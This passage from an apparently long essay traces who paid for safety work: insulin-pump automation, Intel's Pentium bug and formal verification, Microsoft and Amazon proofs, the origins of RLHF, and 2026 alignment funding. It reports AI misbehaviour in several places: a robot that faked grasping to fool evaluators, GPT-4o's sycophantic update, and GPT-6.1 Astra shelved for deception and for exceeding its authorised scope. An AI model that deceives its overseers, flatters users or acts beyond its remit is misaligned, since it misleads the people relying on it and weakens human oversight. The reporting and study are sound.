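Medtronic had not planned to sell an automated system until 2019, but FDA staff met with the company monthly from 2013 to speed up development. In September 2016 its MiniMed 670G became the first approved hybrid system, meaning that the user still has to enter meals into the pump. The pivotal trial followed 123 adolescents and adults for three months. Time with low glucose fell by 44%, and time with dangerously high glucose by 11%. The trial had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention participants received.

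*Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* reports a 2022 trial in which 161 adults used either the iLet, a system from Beta Bionics, or their usual treatment for 13 weeks. The iLet group's time in the target glucose range rose by 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day, with no significant difference in low glucose. In 2025, Kudva and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that automated insulin delivery also improved glucose control in 319 adults with type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin.

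Some patients and their families built their own insulin delivery systems instead of waiting. Bryan Mazlish, who wrote stock-trading algorithms, built one for his wife and young son, and stayed up all night to watch it the first night his wife used it. In 2014 Dana Lewis, who has diabetes, built another with Scott Leibrand and Ben West. They published the design as OpenAPS so that others could copy it. The FDA was "absolutely unenthusiastic", in Beck's words, but it could not stop people from sharing instructions.

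Users of home-built systems gave up the regulator's review and a manufacturer's liability in exchange for choosing their own glucose targets and getting improvements years earlier. They were better informed about their risk than Therac-25 patients, since they could read the code and watch every dose, though the children among them depended on their parents' judgement. In 2022 Burnside and colleagues published a randomised trial in New Zealand that assigned 97 people to either an open-source system or a sensor and an ordinary pump. The open-source group spent 14 percentage points more time in the target glucose range, and neither group had severe hypoglycaemia. In 2023 the FDA cleared a product built from another home-made system, Loop.

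### Was it only thirty years of learning?

The simplest explanation for the difference, that engineers and regulators learned from accidents like those at Tyler, is partly right. By 2012 the FDA knew to ask about each part of a system and the links between them. The danger was also more familiar, since everyone who treated diabetes knew that insulin could kill, whereas the staff in Marietta had never seen a radiation overdose of that size.

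AECL already knew about interlocks, because its earlier machine, the Therac-20, had them. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed the Tyler patients. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited their entries in odd ways blew its fuses as often as three times a week, but the hardware kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. Once physicists and regulators had a say in the Therac-25's design, AECL agreed to add independent hardware protection in 1987, about two years after the first accident, but it did not finish the work until at least 1988.

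Engineers and regulators have also learned unevenly from the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* (2017) that engineers were still replacing hardware protection with software, that radiation overdoses continued, and that the FDA's follow-through had been weak. Boeing was making a similar mistake with the 737 MAX around the same time.

It's harder to say what the patients' money caused. The FDA would probably have insisted on suspension and a manual mode whoever paid, and Medtronic designed its own product. JDRF's influence is clearer in the simulator, the plan to begin with a pump that could only withhold insulin, and the timing. The charity also had a financial interest, since it and the Helmsley Charitable Trust gave Medtronic $17 million to improve its sensors in return for royalties if the work led to products.

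Diabetes also lasts a lifetime, so patients and their parents have decades to organise, raise money and learn the technology. Most Therac-25 patients were treated for a few weeks, and they had no comparable group to ask AECL what the error message "Malfunction 54" meant.

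## Proof paid for by companies: chips, drivers and cloud services

AECL could deny the Therac-25's fault for months because it was so hard to reproduce, but in late 1994 anyone with a new PC could reproduce a fault in Intel's Pentium processor by typing one division into a spreadsheet. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. The Defense Department had struggled to get manufacturers to adopt formal verification, but Intel then made it a routine part of designing its arithmetic circuits. Microsoft and Amazon later paid for proofs about their own software, and no regulator required any of the three companies to do this work.

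### One wrong division

The Pentium, released in 1993, divided numbers about twice as fast as its predecessor because it used a form of long division in base four. At each step the chip chooses a digit from −2 to 2, subtracts that many times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies what is left by four. A negative digit can correct a previous digit that was slightly too large, so the chip can look up each digit in a table using only the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor.

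The table had 2,048 cells. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the transistors on the chip, finds that 16 cells held 0 where they should have held 2. Eleven of these have no effect, but the other five can produce wrong answers.

Tim Coe, an engineer at another chip company, worked out the Pentium's division method from its published errors and predicted that the chip would get 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 wrong. He then drove to a computer shop to check. The chip scales both numbers by powers of two, so it divides roughly 1.0004 by 1.5. The first eight quotient digits cause no trouble, but at the ninth the remainder is about 3.94.

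- **What should happen.** The digit is 2. The chip subtracts 3.00 from 3.94, leaving 0.94, and multiplies by four to get 3.77.
- **What happened.** The remainder and divisor point to one of the five bad cells, so the digit is 0. The chip subtracts nothing and multiplies 3.94 by four, which gives 15.77. The circuit can only represent values between −8 and 8, so it loses 16 and continues from −0.23.

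The Pentium's answer was 1.33373906 instead of 1.33382044. Multiplying the correct answer by the divisor gives back 4,195,835, but the Pentium's result was 256 too low, according to MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*. That 256 is the lost 16 converted back to the scale of the original numbers.

Intel blamed a script that had dropped entries while copying the table into the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* argues that the missing entries follow a wrongly calculated boundary, which suggests a mathematical mistake. Robert Colwell, who designed Intel's next processor, says instead that engineers relied on a faulty proof to shrink the table at a late stage, and that the testers trusted them. His account is doubtful because the older chip from which the table supposedly came had no such table.

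Intel's testers had found the error by mid-1994, and the company had quietly corrected the design. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, found it independently and reported it in October. Intel replied that a typical user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. That estimate assumes roughly 900 divisions a day, since about one random division in 9 billion goes wrong. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also made a competing processor, calculated that errors could appear every few days, and stopped shipping the machines on 12 December. Intel had been replacing chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy, but a week after IBM's announcement it offered replacements to everyone.

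Nicely seems to be the only person who came across the error in real work, so the cost to Intel had little to do with any harm it caused. Ken Shoemaker, one of the Pentium's engineers, thought the outcry was so great because customers could easily produce the wrong answer themselves.

### From testing to proof at Intel

Intel was interested in proof before the Pentium error. O'Leary (2016), in *Chips with Confidence*, says that from 1990 to 1994 Intel and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium, paid for university research on verifying arithmetic circuits. The error gave Intel a reason to bring this work in-house. The company announced the $475 million charge in January 1995 and formed its own verification research group early that year. By 1998 the group had verified the whole arithmetic unit of the next processor, the Pentium Pro, and Intel's product teams have used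 the methods since 1999.

The main method is symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on variables instead of the particular numbers used in ordinary testing. For a circuit that adds two single bits, p and q, the simulator returns the formulas "p and q" for the carry and "p or q, but not both" for the sum. If the formulas match the specification, the circuit is correct for every input. Four ordinary tests would cover this example, but an operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, or about 10^48. The formulas for a large multiplier are too big for a computer to handle, so engineers verify the circuit in stages and use a theorem prover to show that the stages together perform a multiplication.

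Bentley's *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* describes the first large-scale use of proof, on a chip that went on sale in 2000. Ordinary simulation of the whole design ran at a few cycles per second. By the time the design went to the factory, several thousand computers had simulated about 238 billion cycles, which a 1 GHz chip would run in about four minutes. Engineers also maintained over 10,000 proofs, mostly about arithmetic and instruction decoding. The proofs exposed just over 100 of the 7,855 logic errors that Intel found before manufacture, including about 20 that Bentley believed no other check at that stage would have found.

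Two of the errors could have led to another recall. One affected multiplication and occurred for about one in 5 × 10^20 random pairs of numbers. A machine trying a billion pairs a second would need about 16,000 years, on average, to find it.

Proof was hard to justify at this stage because it supplemented testing. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues explain in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that thorough testing finds most errors and gets most of the credit, while finding the few that remain takes a great deal of proof work. For the Core i7, launched in 2008, Intel made proof the main check on the execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out calculations. The team dropped its usual method of generating random tests until they covered a long list of interesting cases. It specified and verified more than 2,700 internal instructions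 in about 20 person-years, similar to the effort behind seL4. A testing team would have been about the same size or slightly smaller.

Three errors in the cluster reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other cluster. Tests of the full chip design caught two more that the proofs had missed. Three of the five errors were missed because the specification was wrong, and the other two because nobody had finished the proof in time.

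### Microsoft and other companies' drivers

A device driver is the software that lets an operating system use a device such as a printer or graphics card, and the device's manufacturer, rather than Microsoft, usually supplies it. Most Windows drivers run inside the kernel, so a faulty one can crash the whole machine. Users see such a crash as a failure of Windows, as Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) observe in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*. In *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers*, Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2006) attribute 85% of Windows XP crashes to driver errors.

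Microsoft researchers started a project called SLAM in 2000 to check whether drivers follow the kernel's rules. They did not try to prove that a driver does its job, such as printing a document. One typical rule is that a driver must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock, which stops two parts of the system from changing the same data at once.

Suppose a driver acquires the lock if a variable x is greater than zero, copies some data, and then releases the lock if x is greater than zero. SLAM checks it as follows:

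1. **Abstract.** SLAM builds a simplified program with the same branches and loops that records only one fact, whether the driver holds the lock. It ignores x and the copied data, and treats each "if" as a choice that could go either way.
2. **Check.** It explores every path through the simplified program and finds one that skips the first "if" and enters the second. On this path the driver releases a lock it never acquired.
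3. **Test the path.** It asks whether the real driver could take that path. It could not, because x would have to be greater than zero at one point and not at the other.
4. **Refine.** SLAM adds a second fact, whether x is greater than zero, and repeats the check. Now both branches always go the same way and no path breaks the rule, so the real driver obeys it too.

The simplified program allows everything the real one can do and some things it cannot, so it keeps every real violation but may add false ones. SLAM may keep refining forever, and it cannot always rule out a false alarm. According to *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, SLAM still gave a definite answer in more than 96% of runs on large classes of drivers.

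SLAM became the engine of Static Driver Verifier, which Microsoft gave to driver developers. Early runs found defects in Microsoft's own drivers and in the sample drivers it published for other companies to copy. By the team's count, the version released with Windows 7 found 270 real errors in 140 drivers. People outside the research group first thought that writing rules took a doctorate, but Microsoft then trained ordinary engineers and summer interns to do it, and every intern wrote rules that found real errors. The rules also influenced a new driver interface, because its designers tried to change any part whose rules were awkward to express.

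Microsoft later replaced the engine with Corral. *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral* (2014) describes how Corral explores a program only up to a bound, chosen to give enough coverage without overwhelming the analysis. The search can miss errors beyond that bound, so Microsoft accepted a weaker guarantee to get a tool that worked better on real drivers.

### Amazon's designs and its permission checks

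Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage, and customers expect it never to lose their files. In 2011, its engineers began writing formal specifications in TLA+, a language designed by Leslie Lamport, who had earlier worked on NASA's SIFT computer. An engineer describes a design as a set of states and permitted steps, and a program explores every sequence of steps for a small version of the system, such as one with three machines.

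*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that this method uncovered three errors in DynamoDB, a database service. One could have lost data after a certain combination of failures and recoveries, and the shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. The method also found errors in Amazon's file storage and virtual disks, and engineers new to it got useful results within two or three weeks. Like an A1 proof, the method covers the design but not the code.

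AWS has since rewritten the program that decides whether each request is permitted, which runs about a billion times a second. Over four years, engineers wrote the new version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it met a specification of how the old one behaved. AWS deployed it in 2024 without incident, and it ran three times as fast. The proof let engineers change code they would otherwise have been afraid to touch, so it gave Amazon a commercial benefit as well as protection.

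### AI writes the proof and a small program checks it

Proof has always required scarce specialists, and AI may remove much of that need. Byron Cook of AWS, who had worked on Microsoft's driver checker, describes one approach in *The Great Security Update*, a late 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Generative AI searches for a proof, and a small program checks it. The checker accepts only steps that follow a short list of logical rules, so a bad proof fails even if the AI that wrote it is unreliable or malicious.

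Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models precise specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in a verifier for the Rust language and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant that demands more detailed proofs. Those models date from 2025, so the results probably understate what AI can do in late 2026.

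Cheaper proofs do not prevent mistakes in the specification, which caused most of the errors that Intel's proofs missed in the Core i7. Cook thinks engineers should state the few properties that matter, for example that a system never writes passwords to its logs or that certain data never leaves a region, and let people or AI decide how to satisfy them. Some properties are hard to state precisely. AWS sells "automated reasoning checks", which translate a document such as a staff handbook into logical rules and test an AI system's answers against them. Customers can run test cases and correct the rules, but no proof can establish that the rules match the handbook's intended meaning.

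### When a company pays for proof

All three companies would have borne much of the cost of the failures they tried to prevent. Intel could not repair the Pentium's table after sale. In *Floating-Point Verification*, Harrison (2007) gives this as one reason to verify hardware, since an error may force the maker to replace the product. If we assume an engineer costs $500,000 a year, the Core i7 proofs cost about $10 million. O'Leary cites a 2003 estimate that another error like the Pentium's could cost Intel $12 billion.

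Intel had responded differently to an earlier arithmetic fault. Some of its 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly at certain temperatures and voltages. Intel labelled the faulty chips for 16-bit software only and sold them, and customers soon forgot about the problem. That fault was electrical, so a proof about the chip's logic would not have caught it. Still, the two episodes suggest that Intel's spending depended more on how much an error cost the company than on how serious the error was.

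The companies also chose properties that they could state briefly and reuse. The rules of arithmetic don't change between processors, and Microsoft could check thousands of drivers against one locking rule. O'Leary says that many of Intel's later proofs build on those for the Pentium 4, and that the effort of verifying a design matters less than the effort of verifying it again after every change. Outside arithmetic, Intel's engineers mostly describe what a design should do in English, tables and diagrams, which are not precise enough for a prover to use.

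The proofs also had to keep up with the product. Intel reran some of its Core i7 proofs every night and all of them every week, so designers quickly learned when a change had broken something. Digital's security kernel, by contrast, was still in testing when customers were moving to a different kind of computer.

### The 1997 prediction

MacKenzie and Pottinger judged in 1997 that companies were unlikely to demand proof of security products soon. They were right about buyers, as the market for A1 systems had already failed and no similar market has appeared since. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) also reports that industry made little use of formal methods in the 1990s, and cites a 1997 study that attributed this to added cost, difficult mathematics and poor tools. It says research has since eased all three problems.

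They did not anticipate that sellers would pay for proof without being asked. Intel already had its verification group by 1997, but the group was proving that chips gave correct answers, not that they kept data secret. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that let one program infer another's data from small timing differences on processors from Intel and other companies. Proofs that every instruction returned the right result did not prevent these attacks, and few customers had asked for protection against them.

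The prediction fails more clearly for cloud services. Amazon proved its permission checks correct although customers did not require this as a condition of buying. Because AWS runs the software itself, a flaw could expose many customers at once, and they would blame Amazon. Sellers of security products in the 1980s had less to lose from a flaw because their licences usually disclaimed responsibility.

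### Public money behind private proofs

Governments had paid for much of the research that the companies relied on. Intel's and Microsoft's tools both use binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing logical formulas. DARPA funded the work at the California Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s that made these diagrams practical. *Word Level Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke and Zhao, 1995) introduced a way to verify arithmetic circuits. The National Science Foundation, DARPA (then called ARPA), the Air Force and the industry's own Semiconductor Research Corporation funded that research. Intel hired Zhao the same year and soon applied the method to the Pentium Pro.

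Microsoft's researchers wrote most of SLAM in a programming language from INRIA, France's national computing research institute, and used a software library from the University of Colorado. Their first interns were doctoral students from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. INRIA also produced CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) that has been proved correct. In tests that found hundreds of errors in mainstream compilers, researchers found none in CompCert's verified parts. The aircraft maker Airbus has since adopted CompCert.

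Public sponsors had funded general methods for reasoning about circuits and programs, and the companies decided which properties to prove with them. Corporate laboratories also did some of the basic research. Digital's research laboratory funded the theorem prover that Microsoft later used in SLAM, and Lamport developed TLA+, which Amazon later used, while working there.

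## Preference training: from safety research to product feature

Intel's engineers could state exactly what a correct multiplication is, but nobody has a comparable specification for a helpful answer to an ordinary question. Preference training doesn't need one, because people compare a system's answers and the system learns from their choices. The best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began as safety research, and within five years OpenAI was using it to make a commercial product easier to use.

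### A backflip that was hard to specify

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A video game supplies the reward as a score, but for most tasks somebody has to write a formula, and the system may find a way to earn the reward without doing what that person intended. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) connected this problem to the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from human values. Three of the six researchers worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind. The DeepMind researchers, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), warned in *Learning through human feedback* that getting a goal "even a bit wrong" could lead to dangerous behaviour.

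Safety motivated Christiano and colleagues, but they also wanted to use reinforcement learning on tasks whose goals are hard to define, and they required the method to take little of people's time.

They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the system trained on those predictions instead of a score. After 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on the games were mixed. In a driving game, human feedback worked better than the real score, but in Qbert the system never got past the first level.

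The team also taught a simulated robot to backflip using about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), its staff spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a less elegant backflip.

The early experiments also exposed weaknesses. One robot trained to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. In Pong, when the researchers collected all the feedback at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it hit the ball back and forth endlessly.

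### Who paid in 2017

The researchers thanked OpenAI and DeepMind for their support and named no outside funder. DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet, while OpenAI was still a non-profit that depended on donations. In March 2017, three months before the paper appeared, OpenAI received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also got a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years so that it could influence how the organisation was run.

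The grant was for general support and did not specify what OpenAI should research, and the experiments were probably under way before the money arrived. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. The funder's ideas about which safety research mattered therefore came partly from people it was funding, much as Kevles described for Cold War physics.

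### From comparisons to behaviour

The reward model gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person will choose. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in a similar way.

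Suppose a user asks an assistant to review a business plan that underestimates its costs. In this invented example, the assistant might give one of three answers:

- **A** praises the plan and points out the mistake.
- **B** only praises the plan.
- **C** only points out the mistake.

If people choose answer A over answer B in 80 of 100 comparisons, and B over answer C in 60 of 100, scores of 1.79 for A, 0.41 for B and 0 for C reproduce both results. The scores predict that people would choose A over C 86% of the time, although nobody compared those two. A real reward model also scores answers that nobody has seen, which makes the method affordable.

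In the last stage, the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The assistant could drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly, so the trainers subtract a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from where it started. They choose the penalty's weight.

This stage can exaggerate people's preferences. Suppose the assistant starts out giving answer B half the time and answer C the other half. With a penalty weight of 1, it scores highest by giving B 60% of the time, which matches people's choices. With a weight of 0.1, it scores highest by giving B about 98% of the time. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, but it can still turn a modest preference for empty praise into a strong habit.

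### InstructGPT

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained to predict the next word of text from the internet, not to do what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how preference training turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story.

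OpenAI researchers first hired contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. This produced comparisons efficiently, since a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the assistant to score highly on it, using about 31,000 prompts from customers.

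InstructGPT's results explain why preference training spread. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

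The improvement in safety was smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it did no better on tests of bias. When the prompt asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm.

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model in its API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product.

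### Whose preferences

The preferences in InstructGPT came from only about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Contractors agreed with each other on which answer was better about 73% of the time, but to save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison.

The researchers also influenced the results, because they wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected this was partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions.

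OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with these groups, not with human values in general. They also warned that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people might not want.

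Contractors put helpfulness to the user first in training, even if the request might be harmful, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was "what we really care about". Training the model to refuse would have required difficult design decisions, which the researchers left for later. They had also asked contractors to judge whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but stopped because this took too much guessing about how customers would use the answer. Helpfulness was easier to judge from the text alone, and it had more weight in training.

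One experiment comes close to the comparison Forman's argument requires, in which the same technology develops under a different influence. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of standard research tasks instead of customers' prompts. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions in 78% and 79% of comparisons. Researchers had built the collections around tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%. Contractors judged the models on customers' prompts, which favoured InstructGPT, but the experiment does suggest that the source of the prompts made a large difference.

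### An update that users liked

By 2025 OpenAI was also collecting judgements from ordinary users, who could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer in ChatGPT. On 25 April it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then one of its main models, noticeably more sycophantic. Its answers flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

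OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI followed the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

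This is the company's own early assessment, and outsiders could not check how much each change contributed. The thumbs ratings may not be the only cause, because ordinary preference data can also reward flattery. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that people judging answers sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, October 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who consulted a sycophantic model about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers higher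 in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Companies have since replaced those models, so the 50% figure may be out of date, but people probably still react as the participants did. Those reactions suggest that a company guided by satisfaction ratings has a commercial reason to keep its models sycophantic. The ratings leave out the other person in the conflict, who bears some of the harm.

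### Companies also pay for what users do not request

When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it was testing its models for deception mostly to track progress, not to decide whether to release them. It promised that from then on, deception, invented facts and personality problems could block a launch, even if users liked the model.

About 17 months later, OpenAI cancelled a launch on such grounds. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and the Wall Street Journal had reported that the model would appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without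 checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its own actions.

OpenAI had described the model as state-of-the-art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science, so the decision probably cost it some sales. But the decision also partly served OpenAI's commercial interests. A business that lets an AI agent work in its files and accounts needs the agent to stay within its instructions and report accurately what it did. OpenAI is also at risk if an agent fails to do so, and Jain said it wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. Amazon had a similar reason to prove its permission checks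 correct.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for a decision that seems to have been its own, but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection is sound even if OpenAI decided correctly, because the company set the standard itself and a competitor with a similar model could set a lower one.

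Anthropic has also paid for alignment work that its users probably did not request. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at the company. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

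This is good evidence that companies will fund work to reduce sycophancy even though users reward it. But the agents worked on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. If this kind of research becomes cheap, the failures that are easy to score will probably get most of the attention, as helpfulness did in InstructGPT.

### Why the method spread

Commercial demand explains much of how preference training developed, but not where it came from. In 2017, when OpenAI used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, the company had no product that needed it. Later, customers' prompts determined which tasks contractors judged, and by 2025 at the latest, users' clicks were part of the reward.

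Technical success was probably necessary as well. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had required, and preference training raised contractors' approval more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. The evidence is partly circular, because contractors' approval was both what the training maximised and the main measure of the result. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of a few individuals, but their approval still reflected only what they noticed.

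There is reasonable evidence that safety researchers deliberately chose a method that companies would adopt. Christiano and Jan Leike worked on both the 2017 and 2022 papers. In the second, the team worried that companies might not adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning the loss of ability or extra cost that comes with aligning a model. Preference training at first made the model worse at some standard tasks, such as translation, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in. The team wrote about the tax after the method had worked, so these remarks are weaker evidence of what the researchers intended in 2017, though they already wanted the method to be cheap at that time. Christiano argued in 2023 that it is hard to work on more difficult alignment problems without first putting basic solutions into practice. Critics reply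 that the method mainly helped companies sell chatbots sooner.

The researchers' choice best explains why a cheap method was ready when OpenAI had something to sell, while commercial demand best explains whose preferences the company trained its models to satisfy. If a medical funder or a regulator had paid for InstructGPT, it might have insisted that contractors prioritize harmlessness in training as well as in evaluation, but this was never tested.

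Preference training would have had the same limit under a public sponsor. A contractor comparing two answers can see which is clearer or more polite, but usually cannot see whether the model has misreported what it did. The robot that only appeared to grasp an object fooled its evaluators in this way in 2017. OpenAI found the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra with tests designed to look for it.

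## Who pays for alignment research in 2026, and what they ask for

OpenAI paid for the tests that found deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, but neither it nor its main competitors appear to have published what they spend on such work. Governments, charities and defence agencies are easier to study because they usually publish calls for proposals that name the properties they want.

The amounts in the table are hard to compare because some cover one project, others cover several years, and a few are upper limits that the sponsor may never reach. Dollar figures for British programmes use the rate OpenAI gave for its own grant, about $1.34 to the pound.

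| Sponsor | Programme or recipient | Amount | Date | Property or result wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Their own teams | Unknown | Continuing | Alignment methods that keep pace with more capable models |
| Civil government, with companies and charities | UK Alignment Project | £27 million ($36 million) | Launched July 2025, first 60 grants in early 2026 | AI that follows human intent and stays under human control |
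| Civil government | ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million ($79 million) | 2024 to 2027 | Machine-checked proofs about critical software and systems |
| Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | Up to $160 million | July 2026 | "Higher-confidence" alignment, or evidence that it is hard |
| Google, charities and ARIA | Multi-agent safety call | Up to $10 million | June 2026 | Safe behaviour by large groups of AI agents |
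| Defence, with a civil science agency | AI Forge | Total unknown; $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | June 2026 | Interpretability, control, resistance to attack |
| Defence | CLARA | Total unknown; at most $2 million per award | February 2026 | Verifiable answers that people can follow |
| Defence | AIQ | Total unknown; one contract is worth $3.7 million | Contract reported December 2025 | Mathematical guarantees of what a model can do |
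| Venture investors | Five start-ups | At least $268 million | 2023 onwards | Mostly protection against attackers |
| Gifts of company shares | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company | October 2026 | No commitment to alignment |

### The companies' own teams

OpenAI described its priorities in early 2026 in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It devotes much of its internal effort to methods that scale, so that "alignment progress keeps pace with capability progress", and it thinks companies are best placed to do work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. It did not say how much this costs. In July 2023 it had promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

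Any published figure for a company's alignment spending would depend on what the company counted. Anthropic keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the business because, as it explained in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), such work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". Preference training, for example, made OpenAI's models somewhat safer and much easier to sell, so an accountant could defend recording it as either safety or product spending.

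The companies are probably still the largest sponsors. A hypothetical team of 100 researchers would cost $100 million a year if each cost $1 million, including computing. That is nearly three times the whole Alignment Project, and a company valued at a trillion dollars could easily afford it.

### Government and charitable grants

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. It launched the fund with just over £15 million from a group that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the charity Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later and brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund.

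In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, UK AISI asks how to build AI that "follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects, and remains under human oversight". It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million.

Many of the projects are far from producing anything a company could sell. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget. A Stanford team wants to make the outcome of training easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component generates hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange.

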